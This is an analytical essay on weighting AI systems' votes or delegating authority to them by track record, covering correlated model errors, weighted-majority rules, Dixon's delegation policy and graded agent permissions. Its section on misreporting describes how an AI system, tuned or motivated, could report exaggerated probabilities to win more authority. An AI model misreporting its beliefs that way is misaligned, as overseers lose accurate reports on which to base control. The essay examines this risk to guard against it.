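Some AI systems are designed so that the voters' own answers determine who was right. In *EMS* (2026), several language models vote one after another, starting with the most reliable. A model's reliability score measures how often it agreed with the group's final answer on similar past questions. The score starts at 1/2 and moves away from it as evidence accumulates. This method needs no outside judge, but a model's score falls when it was right and the majority was wrong. If histocracy weighted votes by such a score, a shared mistake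 would become steadily harder to outvote.

Several commenters preferred prediction markets, in which people bet on what will happen and lose money if they are wrong. HonoreDB later claimed that even a simple average of forecasts, weighted by past performance, would easily beat such markets. Others replied that anyone with such a method could get rich by betting. HonoreDB answered that the method needs many people's separate estimates, which a market's transaction history does not show, and that the markets were too small to earn much from. HonoreDB admitted having no dataset on which to test an algorithm, so the claim was a conjecture.

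### Rejected proposals yield no verdict

A funded project eventually succeeds or fails, but a rejected one may disappear. The post assumes that rejected applicants often find money elsewhere, so the board can still see what happened. A commenter doubted this and warned that members would learn to vote against unusual proposals, since nobody's weight is likely to change if the no side wins.

The numbers in the post also depend on the assumption. Alice has 390 verdicts, which would take 39 years to collect if the board funded ten projects a year and received verdicts only on those.

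Missing verdicts can rank a less accurate voter above a more accurate one. Suppose the board receives 300 applications and funds 30, of which 24 succeed. Of the 270 it rejects, 27 would have succeeded. Dan voted no on every application and was right about 249. Eve voted yes on every application and was right about 51. But only the 30 funded projects have verdicts, so Dan's record is 6 right and 24 wrong, while Eve's is 24 right and 6 wrong. The optimal formula gives Dan a weight of −1.39 and Eve a weight of +1.39.

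Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) explains that a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. Similarly, a judge who detains a defendant never learns whether the defendant would have come back to court. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which testing credit algorithms on approved applicants gave a misleading picture of their accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

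Grant reviewers have a similar problem. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* analyses 39,337 applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. The agency funded 17.4% of them, including most of those with the best scores and very few with poor ones. A study of only the funded projects might therefore find no strong link between scores and later results, even if the reviewers are good at their job. A proper test needs all the applications or a random sample from the full range of scores.

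The foundation could create such a sample by funding ten of its 270 rejected applications at random and counting each verdict 27 times. Dan's record would then improve greatly on average, although ten cases give only a rough estimate. The board would also expect nine of the ten projects to fail. A foundation might accept these failures to learn who judges well, but releasing defendants at random to test a bail judge would be much harder to defend.

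The problem also affects comparisons between people and AI systems that might replace them. If human board members had decided every past grant, an AI system that would have funded different projects would have few verdicts on the choices where it differs from them. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the available data come from the decision system that people want to improve. The commentary discusses statistical methods that Ben-Michael and colleagues developed for this situation and demonstrated in criminal justice.

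The current weights also affect which verdicts the board receives next. If cautious members gain control, the board funds mainly safe projects. A bolder member who votes against these projects because they seem too dull will be wrong about most of them and lose still more weight.

### Five copies of one model

The optimal formula assumes independent errors, and AI voters can violate this assumption completely. Suppose a company adds five copies of one language model to the board. Each copy is right 80% of the time and has a weight of ln 4, or 1.386, so their combined weight is 6.93. If four people with Alice's record vote the other way, their combined weight is 6.90, and the copies win.

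If the copies always give the same answer, their five votes carry only the evidence of one, so the correct comparison is 1.39 for the model against 6.90 for the four people. When the four people disagree with the model, they are right about 99.6% of the time, provided their errors are independent, but the board always sides with the model. Copying software costs very little, so someone could also easily use this method to gain power deliberately.

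The post acknowledges that its weights would count evidence more than once in large groups. One commenter suggested that if Alice and Bob always vote alike, the board should count them as one person. Shapley and Grofman had already described a more general version, which divides voters into blocs, chooses the best voting rule within each bloc, and gives each bloc one weight based on its accuracy. This is optimal if the blocs are independent and a good approximation if the correlations between them are small.

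Identical copies are easy to put in one bloc. Models from different companies are harder to deal with, because they often make the same mistakes too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this overlap with nine models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and classified the second sentence as implied by the first, contradicted by it or neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

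Kohli recorded each model's errors and computed the correlation between every pair of models. The average, r, was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent votes among k voters:

k/(1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

The formula gives nine votes when r = 0 and one when r = 1. At the measured correlation, even an unlimited number of models would provide no more than about 2.6 votes.

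The majority vote of nine models was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with about 94% in a simulation with independent errors. The best single model was right on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the majority by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

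Some of these errors may be reasonable readings that most annotators did not share. But Kohli found almost the same result, 1.99 effective votes, when the models chose the better of two responses, a task with fixed correct answers. Asking the models to reason step by step on the sentence task raised the correlation.

Kohli also weighted each model by its accuracy, which is close to what histocracy would do, and gained only 0.2 percentage points. But this is a rather weak test of histocracy, because the models' accuracies ranged only from 64% to 72%. The five lowest-weighted models could still outvote the four highest, so the weights could do little except break ties. The optimal formula would hardly have changed this. Track records can help much more on a board where some members, like Alice, are far better than others, like Bob.

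Using models from different companies doesn't solve the problem. Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to be more correlated in that study, so using better models may not make the votes more independent.

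Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, help to explain why mixing companies achieves so little. They looked at how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims and their errors have correlation r, the rate of shared mistakes is

p₁ × p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two models that each accept 20% of false claims would both accept 9.8% of them at a correlation of 0.36, and 8.2% at 0.26. Gorbett and colleagues found this same fall in correlation when they paired models from different families and read the models' judgements from their internal activations. But shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and they rose slightly with another way of reading the activations. Choosing more accurate models may therefore help more than choosing more varied ones.

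The size of the effect depends on the task. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.96 among Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek when they predicted share prices, so the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model scored 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer. Even perfect weights cannot help when every model is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) finds such failures among 67 models on open-ended mathematics and coding problems, but almost none on multiple-choice tests.

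People's errors are correlated too. Kohli estimated that panels of ten human annotators provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, roughly twice as many as the nine models but far fewer than ten. In a legislature with two disciplined parties, votes within each party may be almost as dependent as those of the five copies.

### Voting power for AIs on the Internet Computer

*Proposal*, a forum post from February 2025, would give AI systems votes in the running of the Internet Computer, a blockchain platform. Holders of the platform's tokens already lock them up in order to vote on upgrades and other changes. AI systems would read the code of each upgrade and vote as well. Those with a "consistent, beneficial" record would gain influence, and *Proposal* predicts that AI systems will hold more and more voting power as they outperform humans.

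An AI system's voting record is only one of three sources of its power in the scheme. The system would also need tokens locked up in its support, and people could delegate their votes to it. An AI with a mediocre record and rich supporters might have more power than one with a better record. The proposal contains no formula for combining the three sources, and it does not specify who decides whether a past vote was beneficial or how long they should wait before deciding. The record would also have the usual gap for rejected upgrades, since no one could observe how they would have turned out.

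The safeguards include human oversight of critical decisions, a public log of the AI systems' behaviour, and a way to take votes away from a misbehaving system. One person who had worked on similar projects warned that nobody can predict how an AI will vote in unusual cases. A central authority that can override it might defeat the purpose of decentralising. The proposer suggested starting with code updates, where such cases should be rarer.

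Track records also work better for code updates than for most political questions, since people can later find out whether an update introduced a bug. Another participant objected that voting requires belief in a project's vision, which is closer to a dispute over values. The proposer answered that AI systems would start with a small share of the votes and that humans would control their prompts. But whoever writes the prompts could then decide many of the votes, and would benefit from any weight the AI systems had earned under earlier prompts.

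When someone objected that AI models are biased, the proposer replied that they behave like crowds of humans and that a consensus of all available models is "pretty good". Kohli's results suggest that such a consensus may reflect only about two independent votes. The first version of the scheme would use models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic, all represented in Kohli's panel.

### Chairs who misjudge their reviewers

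Histocracy requires someone to judge how competent each voter is, and that person may also make mistakes. Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025), in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, study this problem with academic conferences in mind. Reviewers vote on a question with one correct answer, and a chair weights their votes with the optimal formula. The chair does not know the reviewers' true competence, and estimates it from how often they would agree with the chair's opinion.

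If the chair is right with probability c and a reviewer with probability p, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

c × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p).

A chair who is right 60% of the time would agree with a reviewer who is right 90% of the time in 58% of cases (0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58). The chair would therefore underestimate the reviewer, assigning a weight of 0.32 instead of 2.20.

This does little harm. In an example with five reviewers who are right 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90% of the time, a simple majority is correct 82% of the time. With perfect weights, the best reviewer decides every vote, so the group is correct 90% of the time. With weights from the chair who is right 60% of the time, the group is correct 89.8% of the time. Those weights are all far too small, but only their relative sizes affect the outcome. Abramowitz and colleagues prove that any chair who is right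 more than half the time ranks the reviewers correctly and gives negative weights only to those who are usually wrong.

A chair who is wrong more than half the time gives good reviewers negative weights. This risk matters when a group must choose its chair from its own members. In simulations with 5 or 11 people whose competence was spread evenly over a range, making one of them the chair usually made the group less accurate than a simple majority vote of everyone. A chair helped when nobody in the group was worse than a coin flip. With some other distributions of competence, a single chair helped more often, but adding more chairs rarely helped.

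These results suggest that imperfect verdicts may be good enough to produce useful weights for histocracy, but they assume that the chair makes different mistakes from the reviewers. If the chair is a language model and one reviewer is a copy of it, the two agree on every case, right or wrong. The chair's estimate of the copy's competence is then 100%, and the optimal formula gives the copy infinite weight.

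## A sliding weight between an AI and a human process

An organisation that already has a working decision process can give an AI system a share in each decision and adjust that share as verdicts on past decisions come in. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, studied a simple rule for adjusting such shares. In their setting, someone has to answer a long series of yes-or-no questions without knowing in advance which of several experts is best. The experts predict each answer before the correct one is revealed.

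### Multiplying a weight after each mistake

Each expert starts with a weight of 1. The rule multiplies an expert's weight by 1 − η after a wrong prediction, where η is a number up to 1/2 that the designer chooses, and leaves it unchanged after a correct one. On the next question, the rule picks the side with the larger total weight. This rule needs only a count of each expert's mistakes, whereas the optimal weights for a single vote require an estimate of everyone's accuracy.

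Suppose the insurer's AI system and a claims handler both assess the same 20 claims. The AI system makes 2 mistakes and the handler makes 6. With η = 0.5, the AI system's weight falls to 0.5² = 0.25 and the handler's to 0.5⁶ = 0.016, which gives the AI system 94% of the total. With η = 0.1, the weights are 0.9² = 0.81 and 0.9⁶ = 0.53, and the AI system has only 60%. The AI system's share of authority therefore depends largely on the choice of η, even when the record is the same.

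The share depends only on how many more mistakes one party has made than the other. If the difference is d, the better party's share is 1/(1 + (1 − η)^d). An AI system with 102 mistakes in 2,000 claims would also get 94% against a handler with 106, although the two records are almost identical. Even 2 mistakes against 6 is rather weak evidence that one party is better, because if eight mistakes fell at random on 40 assessments, one of the two parties would have two or fewer about 24% of the time.

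*No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) sets η to √(ln K/T) in a closely related rule, where K is the number of experts and T the number of questions. For two experts and 20 claims, η would be 0.19 and the AI system's share about 70%. If the insurer planned to run the scheme for 2,000 claims, η would be 0.019, and the same record after the first 20 would give the AI system 52%. The formula keeps the total number of mistakes low over the whole period, but it does not estimate how likely the AI system is to be the better judge.

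### The mistake bound and its limits

The rule can't do much worse than the best expert, and Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, give a short proof. With n experts, the total weight starts at n. Whenever the rule makes a mistake, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, and the rule multiplies that part by 1 − η. The total therefore falls to at most 1 − η/2 of its previous value. After M mistakes by the rule, the total is at most n(1 − η/2)^M. An expert who has made m mistakes still has a weight of (1 − η)^m, which cannot exceed the total:

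(1 − η)^m ≤ n × (1 − η/2)^M.

Taking logarithms and simplifying gives

M ≤ 2(1 + η)m + (2 ln n)/η.

This holds for any sequence of questions, even one an adversary picks, and however correlated the experts' errors are. Copies of one model are therefore less dangerous here than in histocracy. If the insurer added four more copies of its AI system, n would rise from 2 to 6 and, with η = 0.5, the last term would rise from 2.8 to 7.2. The copies could therefore cause only a few extra mistakes before their weights fell.

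The bound is nearly useless on a short record. For the 20 claims above, it allows 8 mistakes with η = 0.5 and 18 with η = 0.1. Over 2,000 claims on which the better party makes 200 mistakes, it allows 602 with η = 0.5 and 453 with η = 0.1, so the smaller η gives the better guarantee in the long run.

Both figures are still more than twice the best expert's 200. Arora and colleagues show that choosing at random, in proportion to weight, removes the factor of 2. If the experts who say yes hold 60% of the weight, the rule outputs yes with 60% probability, and the bound then applies to the expected number of mistakes. With only two parties, randomising also makes the exact share matter, because under the original rule the party with more weight wins every disagreement.

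The bound compares the rule only with the best single expert. If the AI system and the handler are both bad at assessing claims, the insurer will be too. Liu and Etesami write in *Online Mixture of Experts* that older methods of this kind converge on the best single expert and can miss a committee that would do better than any of its members. Like histocracy, the simple version of the rule ignores the size of mistakes, but Arora and colleagues' general version takes size into account, within a fixed range.

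A long record can also keep authority where it no longer belongs. Suppose the handler has made 40 more mistakes than the AI system over several years, and then a software update makes the AI system worse. With η = 0.1, the AI system has to make 40 more mistakes than the handler before their weights are equal again. Littlestone and Warmuth describe a variant, for situations where the best expert changes, that stops reducing a weight once it is small enough compared with the total. If the insurer set this floor at a tenth of the total, the weights would be equal after at most 22 extra mistakes by the AI system. Like decay, the floor limits how long old mistakes can keep someone's weight low.

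### Dixon's delegation weight

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, treats the share itself as the decision that an organisation should optimise. The organisation carries out a blend of two recommendations:

u = α × u_AI + (1 − α) × u_Ref.

Here u_AI is the AI system's recommendation, and α is the delegation weight. u_Ref is the recommendation from a reference process that the organisation has validated independently. That process could be a team of people, but Dixon's tests use a reference model for investing. The tests therefore can't show what happens when people in the reference process lose skill as the AI system takes over.

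The AI system produces a recommendation, a confidence score, and a probability for each possible state of the world. The states are hidden. In a financial market, for example, they might be "calm" and "stressed". The organisation first works out how likely each state is from its previous belief and from how often states change. Call this probability Π(i) for state i. It then multiplies Π(i) by the AI system's probability q(i) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

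b(i) = q(i) × Π(i) / (sum of q(j) × Π(j) over all states j).

Suppose the organisation puts the chance of a calm market at 80%, and the AI system's estimate is 60%. Multiplying the two probabilities for each state gives 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for calm and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for stressed, so the new probability of calm is 0.48/0.56, or 86%.

This belief is about the market, not the AI system. The AI system's record enters separately, through a reliability score from past validation. Dixon's α is therefore only partly authority by experience. An AI system with an excellent record could lose authority because the market has become hard to read.

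Dixon measures how hard it is to read with a quantity called Belief-at-Risk:

BaR = H × (1 + D) × C.

H measures the belief's uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1, D measures how far the belief has moved since the previous step, and C is the expected loss. In the example above, suppose stress costs 10% of the portfolio, calm costs nothing, and the organisation's previous belief in calm was also 80%. Then H = 0.59, D = 0.011 and C = 0.0143, so BaR is about 0.0085.

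Because BaR multiplies its three parts, an organisation that expects a larger loss can, oddly, have a lower BaR. If beliefs are stable, an organisation that is 99% sure the market is stressed has a BaR of 0.008, while one that thinks calm and stress equally likely has a BaR of 0.05. The first expects almost twice the loss, but its BaR is much lower because it is hardly uncertain. Dixon does not regard this exact formula as essential, and other parts of the objective can penalise known dangers.

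### How the objective sets α

The organisation chooses α to maximise its expected return minus four penalties:

expected return − λ_risk × risk − λ_BaR × α × BaR − λ_dev × (u − u_Ref)² − λ_int × intervention cost.

The λs represent how strongly the organisation wants to avoid operational risk, delegation under uncertainty, departures from the reference, and the work of reviewing and intervening. BaR adds no penalty when α is 0, because the organisation then ignores the AI system's recommendation.

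A simplified version shows how α responds. Let v be the expected gain from following the AI system completely, and let d be the difference between the two recommendations. If we leave out operational risk, intervention costs and the future, the objective becomes

v × α − λ_BaR × BaR × α − λ_dev × d² × α².

It is largest at

α = (v − λ_BaR × BaR) / (2 × λ_dev × d²),

or at 0 or 1 if this value lies outside that range. With v = 3, λ_BaR × BaR = 1 and λ_dev × d² = 2, α is 0.5. If BaR doubles, α falls to 0.25.

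Dixon's full policy also accounts for how the current choice affects later ones, and picks α from a limited set of values. It is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for a series of decisions when the true state is hidden.

The penalties, like η, are design choices. When Dixon replayed market history, raising λ_BaR from 0.5 to 2.5 lowered the AI system's average weight from 0.746 to 0.539, even though its outputs were the same.

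### Comparison with five simpler policies

Dixon compared the POMDP policy with five simpler ones in simulated markets. Static delegation keeps α fixed. A confidence threshold uses the AI system's reported confidence, and reliability-only delegation uses its past reliability. Bayesian shrinkage pulls the decision strongly towards the reference. The fifth policy imitates SR 11-7, the US bank regulators' 2011 guidance on managing model risk.

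All six policies received the same information, and Dixon scored them on a common "governance utility", which rewards validated value from the AI system and penalises delegation under risk, switching and intervention. The results are averages over 100 simulations for each level of AI quality.

| AI quality | Best policy | Score | Runner-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistently poor | Bayesian shrinkage | −0.0016 | POMDP | −0.0022 |
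| Fragile or unstable | POMDP | 0.0482 | SR 11-7 style | 0.0389 |
| Improving | POMDP | 0.0557 | SR 11-7 style | 0.0077 |
| High | POMDP | 0.0472 | SR 11-7 style | −0.0042 |

Dixon concludes that simple shrinkage is enough when an AI system stays bad, and that the POMDP is the best general-purpose policy when quality is uncertain or changing. But the comparison favours the POMDP, because it chooses α to maximise the governance objective used to score the policies, and the simpler policies do not. An organisation should want a high score only if it agrees with the penalties in that objective.

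Dixon also ranked the policies by Sharpe ratio, which measures investment return relative to volatility. The POMDP and the confidence threshold both had an average rank of 3.00 out of six, and the other four policies averaged between 3.25 and 4.25. The POMDP's lead in the overall ranking therefore comes mostly from the governance score.

The growth rates come from a separate set of 500 simulations per scenario and don't depend on the penalties. The last column below, which is not one of Dixon's results, is a 30–70 average of the growth rates for the AI system and the reference, as a rough guide to what a fixed α of 0.3 would achieve.

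| Simulated AI | Reference alone | AI alone | Dixon's policy | Fixed α of 0.3 (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Fragile | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% | 6.0% |

In three of the four scenarios, Dixon's adaptive policy did about as well as a fixed 30% share probably would have. It seems to have helped a great deal in the fragile scenario, where the AI system fails. The portfolio lost 34.8% of its value at its worst point under the AI system alone, and 12.5% under the policy. Still, ignoring the AI system would have worked nearly as well there. The reference alone grew by 5.3% a year, within the policy's 95% interval of 5.0% to 6.3%.

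### The market replay

Dixon then applied the policy to historical market data and stored AI outputs, which he altered to imitate different levels of reliability.

| AI outputs | AI's average weight | Sharpe ratio, Dixon's policy | Sharpe ratio, AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low reliability | 0.174 | 0.993 | 0.832 |
| Noisy | 0.405 | 0.527 | 1.217 |
| Improving | 0.368 | 1.028 | 0.986 |
| High reliability | 0.539 | 0.393 | 1.556 |

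The policy gave the reliable AI system about three times as much weight as the unreliable one, as Dixon intended. But the investments did worst when the AI system was most reliable, even though following it alone would have produced the best result in the table.

In another test, Dixon gradually moved the AI outputs from a degraded version to the original. The AI system's weight rose from 0.262 to 0.761 and BaR fell from 0.0147 to 0.0102, but the Sharpe ratio also fell, from 1.540 to −0.077. Dixon presents the replay as a test of how the policy allocates authority, not as evidence for an investment strategy, and acknowledges that altering outputs is not the same as measuring forecasting skill. That description is fair, but the purpose of giving a more reliable AI system more authority is presumably to get better decisions, and the replay provides no evidence that decisions improved.

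### Probabilities that affect the AI's own authority

Dixon argues that an AI system should not gain authority simply by sounding confident. In the replay, he varied its reported confidence from 0.031 to 0.232, and its weight stayed at 0.761. He also proves that confidence has no effect on the best α if everything else stays the same. This property is useful, but it follows almost directly from leaving confidence out of the objective.

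The AI system's probabilities, by contrast, affect BaR because they feed into the organisation's belief. In the earlier example, the AI system put the chance of a calm market at 60%, and BaR was 0.0085. If it had put the chance at 99%, the organisation's belief in calm would have risen to 99.7%, and BaR would have fallen to about 0.000008. The large change in belief raises D, but H and C fall much further. This reduces the penalty on the AI system's authority by a factor of more than 1,000, even if the system is wrong about the market.

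Even without exaggerating, an AI system that only repeats what the organisation already believes can make the organisation more certain. Suppose the AI system has read the same history as the organisation and also arrives at 80%. The formula treats this answer as fresh evidence and gives 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 94%.

The reliability score could provide some protection, since an overconfident AI system should eventually do badly in validation. But the objective has no separate term for reliability, so the score can matter only indirectly, for instance by lowering the return the organisation expects from the AI system's advice. A safer design would calculate BaR from evidence that the AI system did not produce. Even in the simulations, the belief's most probable state was the true one only 54.6% of the time.

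### Yes-or-no decisions

Dixon's blend requires that any mixture of two permissible decisions is also permissible. This is usually true of investment portfolios, but often false elsewhere. Suppose the AI system recommends paying €20,000 for a new roof, and the handler recommends paying nothing because the policy excludes this kind of damage. With α = 0.6, the insurer would pay €12,000, which is wrong on either reading of the policy.

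Many decisions about AI advice are choices to accept or reject it. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) argues that the basic unit is a decision to accept or reject a particular AI contribution, even in systems that allow repeated refinement.

The insurer could count yes as 1 and no as 0, and pay whenever the blend exceeds 0.5. But then α works as a switch: raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 lets the AI system decide every claim on which it and the human process disagree, and raising it further to 0.99 changes nothing. Alternatively, α could be the probability that the AI system's answer prevails, as in the randomised version of weighted majority. The insurer might then pay one customer and refuse another with an identical claim, which would be hard to defend.

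Blending the estimates behind the answers usually makes more sense. If the AI system thinks a claim is 90% likely to be valid and the handler thinks 30%, a blend with α = 0.6 gives 66%, which the insurer can compare with its standard of proof. *The Dynamic Verifiable Multi-Agent Human Agentic Loyalty Loop (DVM-HALL) Model* (2026) applies a similar approach to shopping agents. It blends the human's and the agent's ratings of each brand, subtracts penalties for breaking rules such as a budget limit, and picks one brand, with better-rated brands more likely to be picked. The weight on the agent's rating is proportional to a delegation coefficient times a trust coefficient, and the model updates both coefficients after each task.

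*An Entropy-based Framework for Hybrid Coalitions in Game Theory. Part I* (Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó, 2026) uses a switch instead of a sliding weight. At each step, the human and the AI system each propose an action, and the system chooses which one to carry out using a rule based on how much their patterns of choice differ. In the version the paper develops, the human has final authority and the AI system learns by observation.

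A switch makes it clear whose decision prevailed, but the decisions may be inconsistent with one another. For example, suppose the human prefers A to B and B to C, while the AI system prefers C to A. If the human makes the first two choices and the AI system makes the third, the pair chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A.

### Early luck and random assignment

Weighted majority requires a prediction from every expert on every question. But organisations often send each case to just one party, so only that party's decision gets a verdict.

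Suppose the AI system gets 10% of claims wrong and the handler gets 20% wrong. The insurer gives each of them one claim, then sends every new claim to whoever has the higher success rate so far. There is a 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% chance that the AI system gets its first claim wrong and the handler gets theirs right. The AI system's success rate is then zero and the handler's will always be above zero, so the AI system never receives another claim, even though it is the better decision-maker.

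A longer trial doesn't entirely solve the problem. If each party starts with five claims, there is still a 6% chance that the AI system gets three or fewer right and the handler gets more right than the AI system. The handler is right 80% of the time in the long run, so their success rate will probably stay above the AI system's, which is at most 60%. Early luck can also work against the handler.

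The insurer can prevent this by assigning some claims at random. Freeman and colleagues do so in a version of their rule where the organisation consults one expert at a time. An expert with share π receives the next case with probability

(1 − γ) × π + γ/K,

where γ is the fraction of cases that the organisation assigns without regard to weight. With two parties and γ = 0.1, each receives at least 5% of the claims, however small its share. The rule also divides an expert's loss by the expert's chance of getting the case, so a mistake by a party with a 5% chance counts 20 times, much as the grant-making foundation would count each randomly funded application 27 times.

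Random assignment leads to more mistakes when the party thought to be weaker really is weaker. If its error rate is 10 percentage points higher, assigning it 50 out of 1,000 claims will lead to about five extra mistakes.

Learning also becomes slower. Freeman and colleagues measure this by regret, the extra loss compared with following the best expert throughout. For two experts and 10,000 cases, with losses between 0 and 1, they guarantee a regret of at most 167 when the organisation sees every prediction, and at most 2,608 when it sees only the chosen expert's. These are worst cases, and the one-expert-at-a-time rule did considerably better than its guarantee in their tests on forecasts of American football games.

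Where possible, it is therefore better to ask both parties for a prediction on every case and let only one decide. This works when later events show the right answer regardless of who decided, as market prices usually do. It doesn't work for a rejected loan, because nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Dixon's benchmark avoids this problem because every policy receives the same reliability updates whatever its α, so it doesn't test whether an AI system with little authority could earn it back when it is judged only on the cases it decided.

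### Misreporting to gain weight

The rules so far assume that experts report what they believe. In *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017) asked what happens when experts want as much weight as possible. They were thinking partly of election pollsters, whom the website FiveThirtyEight publicly rated on past performance.

Suppose each expert reports a probability p that a claim is fraudulent. Let r be 1 if it turns out to be fraudulent and 0 if not, and multiply the expert's weight by 1 − η × |p − r|. This looks reasonable, since the penalty grows with the size of the error. But an expert who believes the probability is b expects a multiplier of

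b × (1 − η(1 − p)) + (1 − b) × (1 − ηp) = 1 − ηb + η(2b − 1)p.

The expert does best to report 1 if b is above 1/2, because this expression then rises with p, and 0 if b is below 1/2. An expert who thinks fraud is 49% likely will therefore report 0%. If a second expert is certain of fraud and reports 100%, the two reports average 50%, although the experts' true beliefs average 74.5%. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that in the worst case such misreporting makes the weighted majority rule's loss four times the best expert's, compared with about twice when the experts are honest.

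Penalising the squared error removes this incentive. The expected penalty is then

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = (p − b)² + b(1 − b),

which is smallest when p = b. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Roughgarden and Schrijvers also prove that a group of experts cannot raise its combined weight by agreeing to misreport under such a rule.

Freeman and colleagues point out that experts may care about their share of the weight, which can also rise when others do badly. Suppose one expert out of three thinks an event is 50% likely, and the other two report 0%. If the event happens, the other two lose a lot of weight, so a good score would increase the first expert's share most in that case. The first expert therefore gains by reporting slightly more than 50%, even under squared error. With η = 0.5, however, the best report is about 53%, which raises the expert's expected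 share only from 38.55% to 38.57%. The choice between absolute and squared error matters far more in these examples.

Freeman and colleagues remove even this small incentive by comparing each expert's loss with the weighted average loss:

new share = old share × (1 − η × (own loss − average loss)).

Suppose the AI system has a share of 60% and a squared error of 0.04, and the handler has 40% and 0.36. The average loss is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.168. With η = 0.5, the AI system's share rises to 63.8% and the handler's falls to 36.2%. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) explains that such rules work because, when the new weight is a linear function of the loss, an expert maximises the expected weight by minimising the expected loss. Honest reports also make the guarantee more useful. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) notes that the comparison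 is then with the expert who has the best beliefs, not merely the best reports.

In Freeman and colleagues' tests on football forecasts, the honest rule did almost exactly as well as the ordinary multiplicative one. Both rules received the same forecasts, so the tests don't show how much people would have exaggerated under the ordinary rule. The honest rule assumes that experts care only about their share in the next round. An expert who looks further ahead can still gain from misreporting, though only negligibly in the examples Freeman and colleagues give. They offer another rule that gives such experts no reason to misreport, but it was less accurate in their tests. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) continues this work.

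None of these rules helps when an expert has a stake in the decision itself. Consumer weather forecasters, for instance, often report a 5% chance of rain as 25% because people dislike unexpected rain. A company that sells an AI system to an insurer might gain from lower payouts, and so accept some loss of weight for its system.

An AI system can also misreport without a motive. If its developer tunes it to obtain a larger α under Dixon's policy, the tuning may favour extreme probabilities, because they reduce BaR. Scoring its reports by squared error would discourage this. An AI system that estimates a 60% chance of a calm market has an expected squared error of 0.24 if it reports 60%, and 0.39 if it reports 99%. But someone would have to determine afterwards whether the market had been calm, and in Dixon's model nobody observes the state directly. The organisation would have to score forecasts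 of something it can observe, such as next month's losses.

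## The Digital Apprentice: promotion one skill at a time

The Digital Apprentice gives an AI agent one of a few permission levels for each skill and raises or lowers each level separately. Weber and Taneja, of the company Pheo, published the framework in June 2026. An insurer that adopted it could let an agent settle lost-luggage claims alone while a handler still approved every medical claim. Good work on luggage would not count towards authority over medical claims, so the agent would have to build a second record for those.

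The agent learns one professional's working methods, and that person's corrections serve as the verdicts. The record therefore measures how closely the agent follows the professional's standards. If the handler misreads a clause in the insurance policy, the handler won't correct an agent that misreads it the same way.

### Four levels and the rule for moving up

| Level | What the agent may do | What the human does |
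|---|---|---|
| Observe only | Watch people work and form hypotheses, without producing outputs | Guides the agent's inferences |
| Sandbox | Write isolated drafts | Reviews every draft |
| Draft | Produce outputs intended for use | Approves each one before it has any outside effect |
| Autonomous | Carry out the skill alone, under monitoring | Steps in when exceptions arise |

Only the last level gives the agent authority. Below it, the agent observes or advises.

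To leave the observation level, the agent needs only a human's approval after a set number of sessions. Both later promotions depend on its correction rate, the share of outputs that a human had to correct. The system calculates this rate over successive windows, each containing the same number of outputs. The agent moves up only if:

- its correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier,
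- the rate is at or below a fixed threshold,
- enough of its outputs reach an acceptable quality score, where the organisation has a validated way of scoring them, and
- a human approves the promotion and the system records the approval.

Suppose each window contains 50 luggage claims, and the handler corrects 12, 9, 6 and 3 of them in the first four windows, for correction rates of 24%, 18%, 12% and 6%. The fourth window is the first that the system can compare with one three windows earlier, and 6% is well below 24%. With a threshold of 10%, the agent now qualifies if its quality scores are good enough and a human approves, but with a threshold of 5% it does not qualify. Weber and Taneja let whoever uses the framework set the thresholds.

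The agent has produced 200 outputs by then, but the threshold applies only to the latest 50. Three corrections in 50 outputs are compatible with a long-run correction rate of about 15%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

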